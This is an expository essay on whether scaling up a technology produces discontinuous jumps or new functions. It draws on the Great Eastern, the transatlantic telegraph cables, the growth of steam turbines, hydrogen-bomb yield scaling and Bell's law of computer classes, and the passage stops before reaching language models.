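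The series for standing structures also includes some odd jumps. Rouen Cathedral in 1876 was less than four metres taller than the church that previously held the record, yet it counts as a jump of 307 years. Someone looking at the two spires would not have thought that building technology had changed.

### The Great Eastern

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, which no existing steamship could do. It was 211 metres long and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Brunel was trying to give a steamship a new function as well as set a record.

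Brunel's ship came close to being a scale-up by quantity alone, though it depended on an earlier change of material from wood to iron. Wooden hulls were reaching their limit, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* describes wooden frigates of the same period, about 100 metres long, whose seams opened under the strain. But iron alone can't explain the jump, because the Persia, the largest ship in the world three years earlier, was also made of iron and was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. Brunel's ship added a double hull and watertight compartments, and it used sails, paddle wheels and a propeller together.

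Brunel's Great Eastern was a commercial failure, although the ship itself worked. Neither demand for tickets nor the size of docks had grown to match it. There were never enough passengers for the route to the East, so its owners put it on the Atlantic, where faster ships were already in service. Its first American venture brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected. After a rock tore a 25-metre gash in its outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to hold it.

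The Great Eastern's size was eventually useful for laying the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Grace doubts that the work strictly needed so large a ship. Smaller ships had laid the 1858 cable, although the 1866 cable was about twice as heavy.

No second jump followed the Great Eastern. A longer ship appeared only in 1899, one with greater tonnage in 1901, and one that could carry more passengers in 1913. In a separate study of ship lengths, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that the Great Eastern was about 41 years ahead of its time. This is a tenth of AI Impacts' figure because Sempere counted the years until a longer ship appeared, while AI Impacts extrapolated the slow growth of the previous two centuries. According to Sempere, competition between passenger lines later kept ships growing, but without another such jump.

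AI Impacts also found a curve that nearly removes the original jump. The growth of British warships was accelerating, and it fits the formula

tonnage = 1 / (*c* × year + *d*)^(1/3)

where *c* and *d* are constants and *c* is negative. This is a type of *hyperbola*. As the years pass, the expression in brackets shrinks towards zero, and the predicted tonnage grows without limit. It reaches infinity in about 1869. On this curve a ship of any size at all was due by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, and that is how early the Great Eastern was. The warships themselves had eleven jumps in tonnage and eight in weight on the usual method, more than a fifth of all the jumps in the study. On the hyperbola they had none.

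The curve is a fair objection to the figure of 416 years, because it shows that growth in ship size was already speeding up. Although it fit past growth best, it reached infinite size in 1869, so it failed within about a decade of the Great Eastern's launch. Whatever had driven the acceleration ran into some limit.

According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), a later article from AI Impacts, many of the jumps in ship size and building height happened because somebody had the money and desire to build something huge, and suitable materials and methods already existed. Korzekwa therefore leaves such achievements out of his list of major technological advances. They are some of the clearest examples of quantity producing a jump, but most produced only a bigger version of a familiar thing.

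### The transatlantic telegraphs

Until 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic, even on the fastest ship. In August of that year, a telegraph cable began to carry messages between Britain and North America, but it barely worked. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, because the signals were weak and operators had to confirm and repeat them. President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours. One engineer tried raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages.

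A text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship than by cable at the speed of the Queen's message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* used a message of 140 characters, for which the cable was a jump of 2,085 years. AI Impacts expected jumps to be more likely on such a narrow measure. Land telegraphs and signalling towers had already made messages faster, but they could not affect the transatlantic record until somebody found a way to make them work across the ocean.

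The next working cable came eight years later. A lack of financial support caused most of the delay. The last year was lost because a cable broke and sank after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles. The new cable sent the 140 characters nearly eighty times as fast as the old one, a further jump of 1,335 years. It also gave lasting service, which the economist Helen Fessenden has called the information revolution of its day.

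The 1866 cable is the strongest case of a second jump in the study. Between 1841 and 1856, ships had gained only about 0.2 knots a year. AI Impacts measured the 1866 cable against a trend that already included the 1858 cable and rose by about 25 knots a year, and it was still more than a thousand years ahead. The second jump therefore isn't an effect of measuring against an outdated trend.

The same approach had therefore produced two huge jumps in a row. But the 1866 cable was only about twice as heavy as the 1858 one, far from a tenfold scale-up, and its makers had the experience of an earlier failure. According to Korzekwa, the team behind the 1858 cable had disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and this eventually led to its failure. The 1866 cable succeeded because its makers did the same thing properly, with somewhat more material. The first cable showed that a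 message could cross the ocean within a day, and the second made the service reliable enough for merchants to depend on. One could count these as two changes or as a single change in two stages.

Korzekwa thinks the pattern is common. He says the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, then improves quickly because it has so many easily fixed faults. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. If he is right, a second jump is most likely soon after a new approach appears, while the obvious faults remain. The telegraph fits this. Companies laid better cables about thirty and sixty years after 1866, but AI Impacts found no further jump of more than ten years' progress in the period it examined, which ended in 1928.

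Korzekwa did not test his four patterns systematically, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* on the discussion site LessWrong objected to this way of reading history, in which the writer chooses the period and the measure that suit the story.

Whether the telegraph shows a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of information a system could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables. (The page contains known errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.) Telegraphy as a whole was improving steadily, but the delay for news from across the ocean fell from more than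 a week to less than a day.

### Sempere's check

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere estimated how common jumps are by looking at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which had not been chosen for their jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps "big" and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of the trends in the AI Impacts study.

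Sempere reached most of these verdicts by reading an encyclopedia article and using his judgement, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. For example, the aviation entry in *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records a big jump because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than their predecessors. A reply from the AI Impacts side said that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. The reply also said that some of his categories were as broad as robotics, and a broad field is likely to contain a jump even if jumps are rare.

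Another commenter considered the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless, because a historian with enough records and hindsight can make nearly anything look gradual. The commenter thought a better test was whether the change surprised other people, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that radar had improved through several versions during the Second World War. He still counted it as a jump because it improved so fast and because German submarines became much less effective once their enemies had it.

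Each technology in Sempere's database gets a single verdict, so the sample can't show how often one jump led to another. His earlier study is more helpful here, because it includes a record that jumped repeatedly, the time needed to travel round the world. He found four jumps:

| Year | What changed | Years ahead, counting days saved | Years ahead, counting proportional savings |
|---|---|---|---|
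| 1586 | Later sailors followed the first explorers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Steamships and trains replaced sailing expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aeroplanes replaced ships and trains | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in a spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

Sempere is most confident about the jump of 1931, since his data are best for the years from 1870 to 1961. Only the jump of 1586 came from repeating a voyage in the same kind of vehicle, and each later jump needed a new kind. Ships got much faster during the nineteenth century, but as Sempere remarks, nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating from them.

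## What happened when machines and weapons were scaled up again?

A list of records leaves out most of what engineers had to change to set them, but these changes are better documented for power stations and nuclear weapons. Steam turbines grew more than two hundredfold using the same working principle, and the most powerful bomb became about 700 times as powerful between 1945 and 1952.

### Why larger equipment costs less

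Engineers often use the *six-tenths rule* to estimate quickly what a larger version of a machine will cost. Under this rule, cost rises as capacity to the power of 0.6. A machine with ten times the capacity therefore costs about four times as much (10^0.6 ≈ 4), and each unit of capacity costs about 60 per cent less.

*Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung, 1987) explains that the reason is geometric. The cost of a vessel roughly follows its surface area, while its capacity follows its volume. A boiler that doubles in every dimension takes four times as much metal to enclose eight times as much steam. Cost should therefore rise with capacity to the power of two thirds, so ten times the capacity should cost 4.6 times as much. Similarly, a pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam, according to Hirsh and Sovacool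 in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*.

Larger stations also save labour. In *Scale in Production Systems*, Buzacott, Cantley and colleagues reprint Soviet figures comparing 200-megawatt and 2,400-megawatt power stations. Per megawatt, the larger stations needed 24 per cent as many staff and cost 60 per cent as much to build. Their electricity cost 70 per cent as much to produce.

The exponent varies considerably with the kind of equipment. Phung gives 0.52 for centrifugal pumps and 0.85 for some furnaces and boilers. Most engineering studies put whole coal-fired plants between 0.7 and 0.9, so ten times the capacity would cost five to eight times as much. Phung doubts that a single exponent holds from 100 to 1,300 MW, because larger machines may reach the limits of material strength or manufacturing.

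### Why larger equipment needs a new design

Those limits come from the same geometry. By the *square-cube law*, doubling every length of a machine gives it eight times the weight on four times the supporting area, so each square centimetre carries twice the load. Each square centimetre of steel is no stronger in a larger machine, so any design eventually fails if an engineer keeps enlarging it. Wooden hulls had reached a limit of this kind before Brunel built the Great Eastern in iron.

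In *Who Learns What?*, Cantley and Sahal (1980) generalized this into an account of how technologies grow. They based it on biology, where an organism grows until something limits it and can then grow further only by changing its form. For a technology, the limit may be internal, such as the strength of a part, or external, such as the width of a road.

British generating units provided examples of both. (A generating unit is one turbine and generator, and a station may have several.) British utilities ordered units of 30 and 60 MW until 1950, and by 1966 they were ordering units of 660 MW. As the units grew, engineers had to find new ways to cool the bearings, strengthen the turbine blades and keep the shaft straight. Then the rotor became too heavy for the transport system, which couldn't carry a single load of more than 160 tons from factory to site. Engineers therefore assembled the machine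 at the power station, where it was harder to do the work well.

Power lines went through a similar series of changes as their voltage rose. Below 345,000 volts, lightning determined how much insulation a line needed. At 500,000 volts the main danger was the surge from the line's own switches, at 765,000 the line became noisy, and at 1.1 million it induced charges in nearby objects. Nobody knew what would go wrong above 1.5 million. But some of the remedies were minor. At 500,000 volts, an inexpensive addition to the circuit breakers kept the higher voltage worthwhile.

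Sahal also studied American farm tractors, which had almost stopped improving by the 1940s. Manufacturers had kept modifying the same basic layout until it was too complicated to improve much further. A new kind of hitch for attaching and controlling implements let them simplify the whole machine, and progress resumed. Sahal later argued that the effort to overcome problems that appear at new sizes is itself a major source of innovation. If so, an increase in quantity often leads to a new method. But his examples can't establish how often such efforts succeed, because he and Cantley chose cases in which engineers overcame the limit.

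### Seventy years of larger turbines

Thomas Edison's first commercial power station, which opened in 1882, used piston engines and turned 2.5 per cent of the energy in its coal into electricity. The steam turbine, in which steam spins a rotor directly, was less efficient at first. Power Magazine puts the first turbine generator, built by Charles Parsons in 1884, at 1.6 per cent. Piston engines meanwhile kept getting larger, and *Steam Revolution* (2024) describes the huge ones installed in a Manhattan powerhouse in the first years of the twentieth century. By then turbines were already overtaking them. Utilities stopped wanting piston engines, so nobody knows how much larger they might have become.

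Hirsh and Sovacool trace the growth of turbines in the United States, starting with the company Samuel Insull ran in Chicago. The last row of the table shows the world's largest coal-fired unit in the data from Wilson's *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies* (2009).

| Year | Size of a large new unit | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 5 MW | |
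| 1911 | 12 MW | 2.4 |
| 1929 | 208 MW | 17 |
| 1965 | 1,000 MW | 4.8 |
| 1972 | 1,300 MW | 1.3 |
| 1991 | 1,400 MW | 1.1 |

Between 1905 and 1972 units became 260 times as large. They still worked by letting hot steam expand through a turbine, but almost everything else about them changed. Harvey (2017) lists some of the improvements. In the 1910s, engineers used some of the steam to warm the water going into the boiler, and used waste heat to warm the air for the fire. In 1919 a station in Wisconsin showed that boilers could burn coal as a fine powder, which allowed them to be much bigger. Later plants sent partly used steam back to the boiler for reheating, and this was standard by the 1930s. New alloys let turbines run at higher temperatures and pressures. By the 1960s the best plants were about 40 per cent efficient, and the average plant about 33 per cent.

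As a result, electricity became much cheaper for customers. In 2004 prices, American households paid about 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970. Consumption grew by 12 per cent a year from 1900 to 1920 and by 7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1973. People who had bought electricity for lighting could now afford to run appliances with it. For households, this changed the function of electricity, perhaps several times, as one use after another became affordable. But the larger turbines were only part of the cause, since the appliances also had to be invented and better transmission lines contributed to the fall in price.

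### Why the growth stopped

Efficiency stalled first. The plants that reached 40 per cent efficiency kept breaking down, and utility managers went back to ordering less efficient ones that they could rely on. There was also less left to gain. Generating a unit of electricity takes 40 units of energy from fuel at 2.5 per cent efficiency and 2.5 units at 40 per cent, so the sixteenfold improvement since Edison had saved 37.5 units. No later improvement could save more than another 1.5 units.

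Generating units then stopped getting larger. In units of more than about 1,000 MW, turbine blades became distorted and furnaces gave trouble. In American figures for 1964 to 1973 reproduced by Cantley and Sahal, availability (the share of the time that a unit is able to run) was 91.7 per cent for units of 60 to 89 MW and 72.9 per cent for units of 600 MW or more. The larger units were therefore able to run for about a fifth less time.

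That cancelled much of the advantage of size. With an exponent of 0.8, a unit ten times as large costs 37 per cent less per megawatt to build, but only 21 per cent less per megawatt actually available. With an exponent of 0.9, the saving disappears. A breakdown of one very large unit also removes more of the supply at once, so the utility has to keep more capacity in reserve. *Economies of scale, reliability and generation capacity* compares plans for expanding a power system with small and large units. The small units cost somewhat more to build, but their benefit to reliability more than made up for this.

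Larger units took longer to build as well. Cantley and Sahal give a formula fitted to American plants,

months to build = 22.5 + 52 × (MW / 1,000)

which comes to 28 months for 100 MW and 54 months for 600. Delay was especially expensive in the 1970s, when interest rates were high and safety and environmental rules changed while plants were under construction. Phung illustrates this with an 800 MW plant that costs $1,500 per kilowatt and a 1,200 MW plant that costs $1,300. If the longer construction of the larger plant adds $200 per kilowatt in interest and other charges, there is no saving left.

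Phung uses these costs to explain a disagreement between engineers and economists. Engineers, who priced the equipment and its construction, found clear savings from size. Economists looked at what utilities actually paid, and most found little or no saving for coal plants and only a slight one for nuclear plants.

Slower growth in demand then removed another reason to build big. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth in American electricity use fell to about 2.4 per cent a year. If demand grows at 7 per cent a year, a utility whose customers need 10,000 MW can fill a new 1,000 MW unit in about 17 months. At 2.4 per cent it needs four years, and for most of that time it is paying for a machine that is partly idle.

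Many people in the industry were slow to accept that the technology had stalled. Hirsh, in an earlier book on the industry's decline, argues that after decades of success with the same kind of machine, most managers either did not recognise the technical problems or did not want to believe in them. They concentrated on finance and public relations instead. *Scale in Production Systems* describes research that began in the late 1970s, when people advised the researchers that they could take the benefits of larger generating units for granted. The researchers soon found evidence that utilities were already building units above the most economical size.

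Phung expected larger units to become economical again once designs became standard and regulations settled down. Wilson's data show little sign of this for coal by 2000. The 1,400 MW unit of 1991, at the Zimmer plant near Cincinnati, was only 8 per cent larger than the American record of 1972. Its size was also partly accidental, because the owners had designed the plant for nuclear power and converted it to coal to avoid a $3 billion cost overrun.

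Efficiency started rising again, but with different machines. In a combined-cycle plant, burning gas drives one turbine and its exhaust heat makes steam for another. Scientific American puts the efficiency of such plants at just under 60 per cent. A 1978 law also encouraged American companies to build plants that supplied both electricity and heat for industry. These plants used at least half of the energy in their fuel, though they often produced less than 100 MW, a tenth as much as a large utility unit. Some of the most attractive new plants were now small, after seventy years in which progress had meant larger turbines.

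### Did other energy technologies stop growing too?

Wilson compared power stations with refineries, aircraft, cars and light bulbs. In many cases the size of the largest unit followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again:

size = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the eventual ceiling, *t*₀ is the year in which size reaches half of it, and *b* sets the speed. A technology takes as long to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of its ceiling as from 50 to 99 per cent, but the first period brings a fiftyfold increase and the second not quite a doubling. Someone at the halfway point who expected size to multiply as much over the next few decades as it had over the last few would be badly wrong.

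Nuclear reactors are a good example. The first large one in Britain began at 50 MW in 1956, and within twenty years a German unit had reached 1,300 MW. The record in Wilson's data is 1,500 MW, at a Lithuanian plant in 1984. Jet airliners grew in the same way, if one multiplies the number of passengers by the distance an aircraft can carry them:

| Aircraft | Year | Passenger-kilometres per flight |
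|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707-100 | 1958 | 750,000 |
| Boeing 747-300 | 1983 | 7,000,000 |
| Airbus A380 | 2007 | 8,400,000 |

The increase was more than ninefold in the first twenty-five years and 20 per cent in the next twenty-four. Wilson left out cases that an S-curve didn't fit, so his study doesn't show what share of technologies level off. Wind turbines were still growing when he wrote. Their power depends on the area their blades sweep, which quadruples when the blades double in length. But if every other dimension of the blade doubles too, its weight rises eightfold, so engineers can't simply enlarge an old blade.

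An industry can still build more units after they stop getting larger. *New Evidence in Technology Scaling Dynamics* (Bento, 2013) describes a typical sequence in which companies first make many small units and learn from their faults, then make larger ones, and finally mass-produce the larger size. The savings in this last stage come from manufacturing.

### A problem for the idea of quantity alone

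The economist Bela Gold objected to using "size" and "scale" interchangeably. Cantley and Sahal report him saying that size increases by mere addition, while increasing scale involves redesigning the plant with more specialised parts. Buzacott and colleagues open their book by similarly remarking that scale is more than size.

If Gold is right, scaling up large machines rarely changes quantity alone. A utility that wants 1,000 MW without changing its design can build five 200 MW units, but it gives up some of the benefit of size, because five identical turbines cost nearly five times as much as one. To get the rest of the benefit, it has to build one large turbine, which will need new bearings, blades and perhaps alloys.

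Not all of the benefit depends on larger units, though. *Flexibility of scale in large conventional coal fired power plant* (1981) argues that a station of 1,500 to 5,000 MW made up of 400 to 600 MW units keeps the economies of a large station and adjusts more easily to demand. The units share the site, coal deliveries and grid connection.

How much redesign a larger version needs depends partly on how its components affect one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) summarises an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than microchips, which carry information. For example, changing one part of a turbine alters the forces and heat that reach the others.

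The turbine's growth falls between enlarging one technology and inventing a series of new ones. No utility could have made a 1,300 MW unit by enlarging every part of a 5 MW unit from 1905, so the design had to change too. But the changes were mostly improvements to a known machine, and engineers could work on each problem as it appeared. Replacing pistons with turbines, or adding a gas turbine, was a larger step. For about seventy years, then, power stations grew as their design improved, and they still produced electricity at the end of that time, but at a far lower price.

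### The atomic bomb

The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. That is about 3,400 times its own weight in TNT, while the best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT for the same weight. AI Impacts estimated that the jump equalled thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. It came from a new source of energy, the nuclear chain reaction, not from making chemical bombs bigger.

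It is less clear whether destruction also became cheaper. AI Impacts found no definite jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence was weak. The answer depends largely on whether the cost of the first bombs includes the full $2 billion or so spent on the laboratories and factories that made them. Conventional bombing was also highly destructive by then. About 280 American aircraft burned some 16 square miles of Tokyo in one night in March 1945, compared with the four to five square miles that a single aircraft destroyed at Hiroshima.

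One objection to measuring cost is that it misses the most important change, which was that one aircraft could now destroy a city. When a raid took hundreds of bombers, the defenders could hope to stop enough of them to limit the damage. Once a single aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, a defence that let even a few through had failed. The first atomic bombs could therefore change how governments thought about war even if an explosion cost as much as before.

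### Seven hundred times the yield, nine times the radius

The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, had a yield of 10.4 million tonnes (megatons) of TNT, about 690 times the yield at Hiroshima. However, the destruction did not reach 690 times as far.

A blast spreads in three dimensions. Its pressure at a distance *r* depends roughly on the energy of the explosion divided by the volume it has spread through, which is proportional to *r*³. If buildings collapse at a certain pressure, the radius at which they collapse grows as the cube root of the yield. The area of destruction grows as the square of that radius:

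radius ∝ yield^(1/3)  area ∝ yield^(2/3)

The cube root of 690 is 8.8, so the 1952 bomb's blast would destroy buildings about nine times as far away, over an area about 78 times as large. Much of the extra energy goes up into the air or falls on places that a smaller bomb would have destroyed.

| Explosion | Yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT | Yield (Hiroshima = 1) | Blast radius | Blast area |
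|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large American atomic bomb, November 1952 | 500 | 33 | 3.2 | 10 |
| First hydrogen bomb test, November 1952 | 10,400 | 690 | 8.8 | 78 |
| Largest Soviet test, 1961 | 50,000 | 3,300 | 15 | 220 |

The rule applies only to blast. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so in perfectly clear air the radius at which it starts fires would grow as the square root of the yield, or 26-fold between Hiroshima and the 1952 test, but real air absorbs some of the heat. Radioactive fallout follows the wind and can reach much further than the blast or heat.

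American scientists had estimated the new bomb's effects three years before the test. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to develop the bomb, then known as the "super". Most of the panel's members expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area, close to the 22 to 100 times given by the cube-root rule. The commission itself expected one bomb to obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to its report in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

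The committee did not know whether the super, given the aircraft of the time, would be cheaper than the atomic bomb per area of damage. Smaller versions seemed to have no chance of competing on cost. The second jump therefore raised the same question about cost as the first, and again the people who thought it momentous did not base their view on cost.

### What the second bomb changed

The committee unanimously hoped that nobody would develop the super. Six of its members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb", mainly because of how much it could destroy. A bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles could not be aimed at a factory or a naval base, and using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. Only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its size. In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor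 Rabi said that it went far beyond any military objective and was in practice almost a weapon of genocide.

Yet all eight also thought that the super would add little to the United States' existing ability to retaliate. The six wrote that if the Soviet Union used one, retaliating with the existing stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as using a super. By the end of 1952 that stock had grown to about 800. Even if every bomb had been no stronger than the one dropped on Hiroshima, together they could have devastated as much ground as ten copies of the 1952 device.

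The committee's two judgements are compatible. A weapon too destructive for any military target has gained one function but lost another. It can still deter an enemy, but atomic bombs already did that. The strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must from then on be to prevent wars rather than win them. The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, later judged the 1949 advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

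Others thought that the hydrogen bomb had changed more. In March 1955 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that there was an immense gulf between the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, because the atomic bomb had not carried events beyond human control. He added that the Soviet Union's size and scattered population had given it some protection from atomic bombs, but the hydrogen bomb endangered a larger area and made the country nearly as vulnerable as Britain. In the United States, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had warned in early 1950 that the hydrogen bomb was only superficially a threat to the Soviet Union. It said that no city in the world was safe from the bomb and that none was a better target than New York.

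Churchill's point is the strongest argument that scaling up the bomb changed its function a second time. If a country has too many dispersed targets for atomic bombs to destroy, bombs that each destroy a larger area can make it vulnerable for the first time. But this depends on how many bombs the other side has, and a large enough stock of atomic bombs could have had the same effect a few years later. For governments deciding how to use it, the hydrogen bomb mostly offered more of the same kind of destruction as the atomic bomb.

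In 1949 the scientists who had to make the hydrogen bomb had no working design, and the committee thought that only a full test could settle whether one would work. It thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of success within five years. The new bomb drew much of its energy from joining light nuclei, whereas the atomic bomb split heavy ones. Atomic bombs also continued to improve. Two weeks after the hydrogen bomb test, the United States exploded one with a yield equivalent to 500,000 tonnes of TNT, which was 33 times the yield at Hiroshima but only a twentieth of the hydrogen bomb's. An atomic bomb can hold only a limited amount of fissile material, because too much in one place would start the chain reaction early.

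The 1952 device was also useless as a weapon. It weighed more than 70 tonnes, about 17 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and no aircraft could have carried it to a target. The bomb had to be redesigned before it could be delivered, and the first deliverable American versions were ready in 1954.

### Why warheads shrank

The principle behind the hydrogen bomb allowed a third increase in yield without another new principle. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, nearly five times the yield of the 1952 test. By the cube-root rule, its blast reached only about 70 per cent further. The bomb was too heavy to be practical, and it gave the Soviet Union no military option that smaller hydrogen bombs did not already provide.

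The rule favours smaller bombs. A ten-megaton warhead can destroy only about 4.6 (10^(2/3)) times the area that a one-megaton warhead can, so ten one-megaton warheads can destroy more than twice as much area as a single ten-megaton one. They can also strike ten separate places, and a defender has to stop all of them. From 1970 the United States put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target.

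Better aim also made high yields less necessary. To destroy a strongly protected target, a warhead must land within a distance that grows as the cube root of its yield. Halving the average miss therefore helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. As guidance improved, designers could reduce the yield and use the saved weight for something else. Typical American submarine warheads now yield around 100,000 tonnes of TNT, about a hundredth as much as the 1952 test.

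The United States also made atomic bombs smaller so that it could use them on the battlefield. The General Advisory Committee had recommended more work on such weapons in the same 1949 report that opposed the hydrogen bomb. Within a decade of Hiroshima, the army had an artillery shell with roughly the yield of the bomb dropped there. A commander could now fire a bomb of that power from a gun because it had been made much smaller.

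Missiles shortened the time available for a decision. A bomber took many hours to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and its crew could be recalled on the way. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour and could not be recalled or reliably stopped. Governments began to worry that a surprise attack might destroy their weapons before they could use them, so they kept missiles on constant alert and hid some in submarines.

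Yet the rise in yield had helped to make such missiles worth building. Early guidance was poor, and the US Air Force had been asking for a missile that would land within about 1,500 feet of its target. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised that, with a hydrogen warhead, a miss of two or three miles would be acceptable. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed an area equal to that of a circle about 1.2 miles in radius, so if it had landed three miles from the centre of the city, the centre would have survived. By the cube-root rule, a one-megaton bomb has a radius of destruction about four times as large, or nearly five miles, and would have destroyed the centre from the same distance. The extra yield was enough to make an inaccurate missile useful, but only for people who were also developing a rocket that could carry the bomb.

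## What did repeated scale-ups do in computing before large language models?

Like nuclear warheads, computers became more useful as designers made them smaller, and this happened several times. Gordon Bell, an engineer who helped design some of the first small computers, argues in *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (2007) that a new class of computer forms about once a decade and creates a new industry. A *class* is a group of computers in one price range that people program, connect and use in similar ways. Computing is probably the strongest evidence that a technology can be transformed more than once, because each class reached people who could not have bought or used the one before.

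### A new kind of computer every decade

Computing power per dollar grew, mainly because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors (tiny electronic switches) onto each chip. If it doubles every two years, it doubles five times in ten years, making the same computing power 2⁵ = 32 times cheaper. Computing power that costs a million dollars today would cost about $31,000 after ten years, $1,000 after twenty and $30 after thirty. Bell assumed a doubling every 18 months from 1975 onwards, or about a hundredfold increase per decade.

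The first three prices below are Bell's, and the others are the makers' launch prices for the basic model.

| Class | Early example | Price | New use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | UNIVAC I, 1951 | $1 million or more | Company records, scientific calculation |
| Small shared computer | Bendix G-15, mid-1950s | $60,000 to $120,000 | Calculation by one person at a time |
| Minicomputer | PDP-8, 1965 | $18,000 | Controlling machines and laboratory instruments |
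| Home computer | Apple II, 1977 | $1,298 | Games and learning, then spreadsheets |
| Office personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | $1,565 | Word processing and accounts at every desk |
| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 | $499 with a contract | Maps, photographs and the web in a pocket |

After inflation, the iPhone cost about 1/17,000 as much as the UNIVAC. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years over the same period, it would have grown about 270-million-fold. Most of the classes were therefore both cheaper and far more powerful.

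Established manufacturers seldom pass on the whole gain as a lower price. Bell's explanation is that customers get better value from a more powerful machine than from a cheaper one. Suppose the machine accounts for a quarter of a customer's spending on computing, and the rest goes on staff, programs and everything else. A new model with twice the power at the same price doubles what the customer gets for each dollar. One with the same power at three quarters of the price improves it by only 7 per cent, because most of the bill hasn't changed. So mainframe makers built better mainframes, while other companies built cheaper machines for new customers. Bell counts 92 companies that formed to make minicomputers, of which only IBM and HP still made computers in that class by 2000.

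The dates are less regular than the law implies. The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell*, an obituary, lists the eras more neatly, one for each decade, including cloud computing in the 2000s, and suggests generative AI for the 2020s. But cloud computing is a way of renting large computers, so it is hardly a cheaper class of machine. Supercomputers don't fit the pattern of falling prices either. Bell describes them as the largest computers anyone can build at the time, and for decades they have mainly done scientific calculations on an ever larger scale.

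### What each class needed besides cheaper chips

Bell's definition of a computer class includes more than chips. A class forms when new hardware comes together with a way of programming it, a network, an interface and applications. The home computers of 1977 needed higher-capacity memory chips as well as a cheap processor. Two years later, the spreadsheet program VisiCalc gave people a reason to use an Apple II at work. Windows, icons and a mouse made personal computers much easier to use. The web needed browsers and fibre-optic cables, and phones needed radios, batteries and small touchscreens.

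A poor design choice could also waste some of the benefit of cheaper chips. The first IBM PC used a processor that could address only one megabyte of memory. Bell thinks this held back the personal computer by a decade, because the industry had to wait for Intel to change the design.

Before 1971, the components of computers also changed, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, so these are not strictly cases of quantity alone. After 1971, every new class of computer used the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, and the basic way of making computers more powerful stayed much the same. The first microprocessor went into a desk calculator. Later ones powered home computers, then office machines, and eventually phones. This later period is the clearest evidence that growth in one quantity can help change a technology's function several times.

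Bell also suggested a test for new classes. He expected tiny wireless sensors to become the largest class, with billions or even trillions attached to ordinary objects, but he thought they would count as a true class only if people found new applications for them. If they merely replaced the wires in existing heating or factory control systems, they would be a cheaper version of the same thing. This condition remains in the published version of his essay, *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008).

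### Waiting for a price or waiting for an insight

John Wentworth's *Two Kinds of Technology Change* helps explain why cheaper computing could have this effect. Some inventions become practical only when prices change, because people already have the idea but can't make it profitable. Others need an insight, because people already want the thing and many have tried to make it, but nobody knows how. Wentworth's examples of the second kind are the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Edison's light bulb, which both followed many failed attempts and spread quickly once they worked.

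His main example of an invention that became worthwhile only after a price fell is the printing press. Before paper became cheap in Europe, a 150-page book took the skins of twelve sheep, which cost far more than the copying, so printing would have saved only the smaller part of the cost. Once paper was cheap, copying became the main expense, and a machine that reduced it was worth having.

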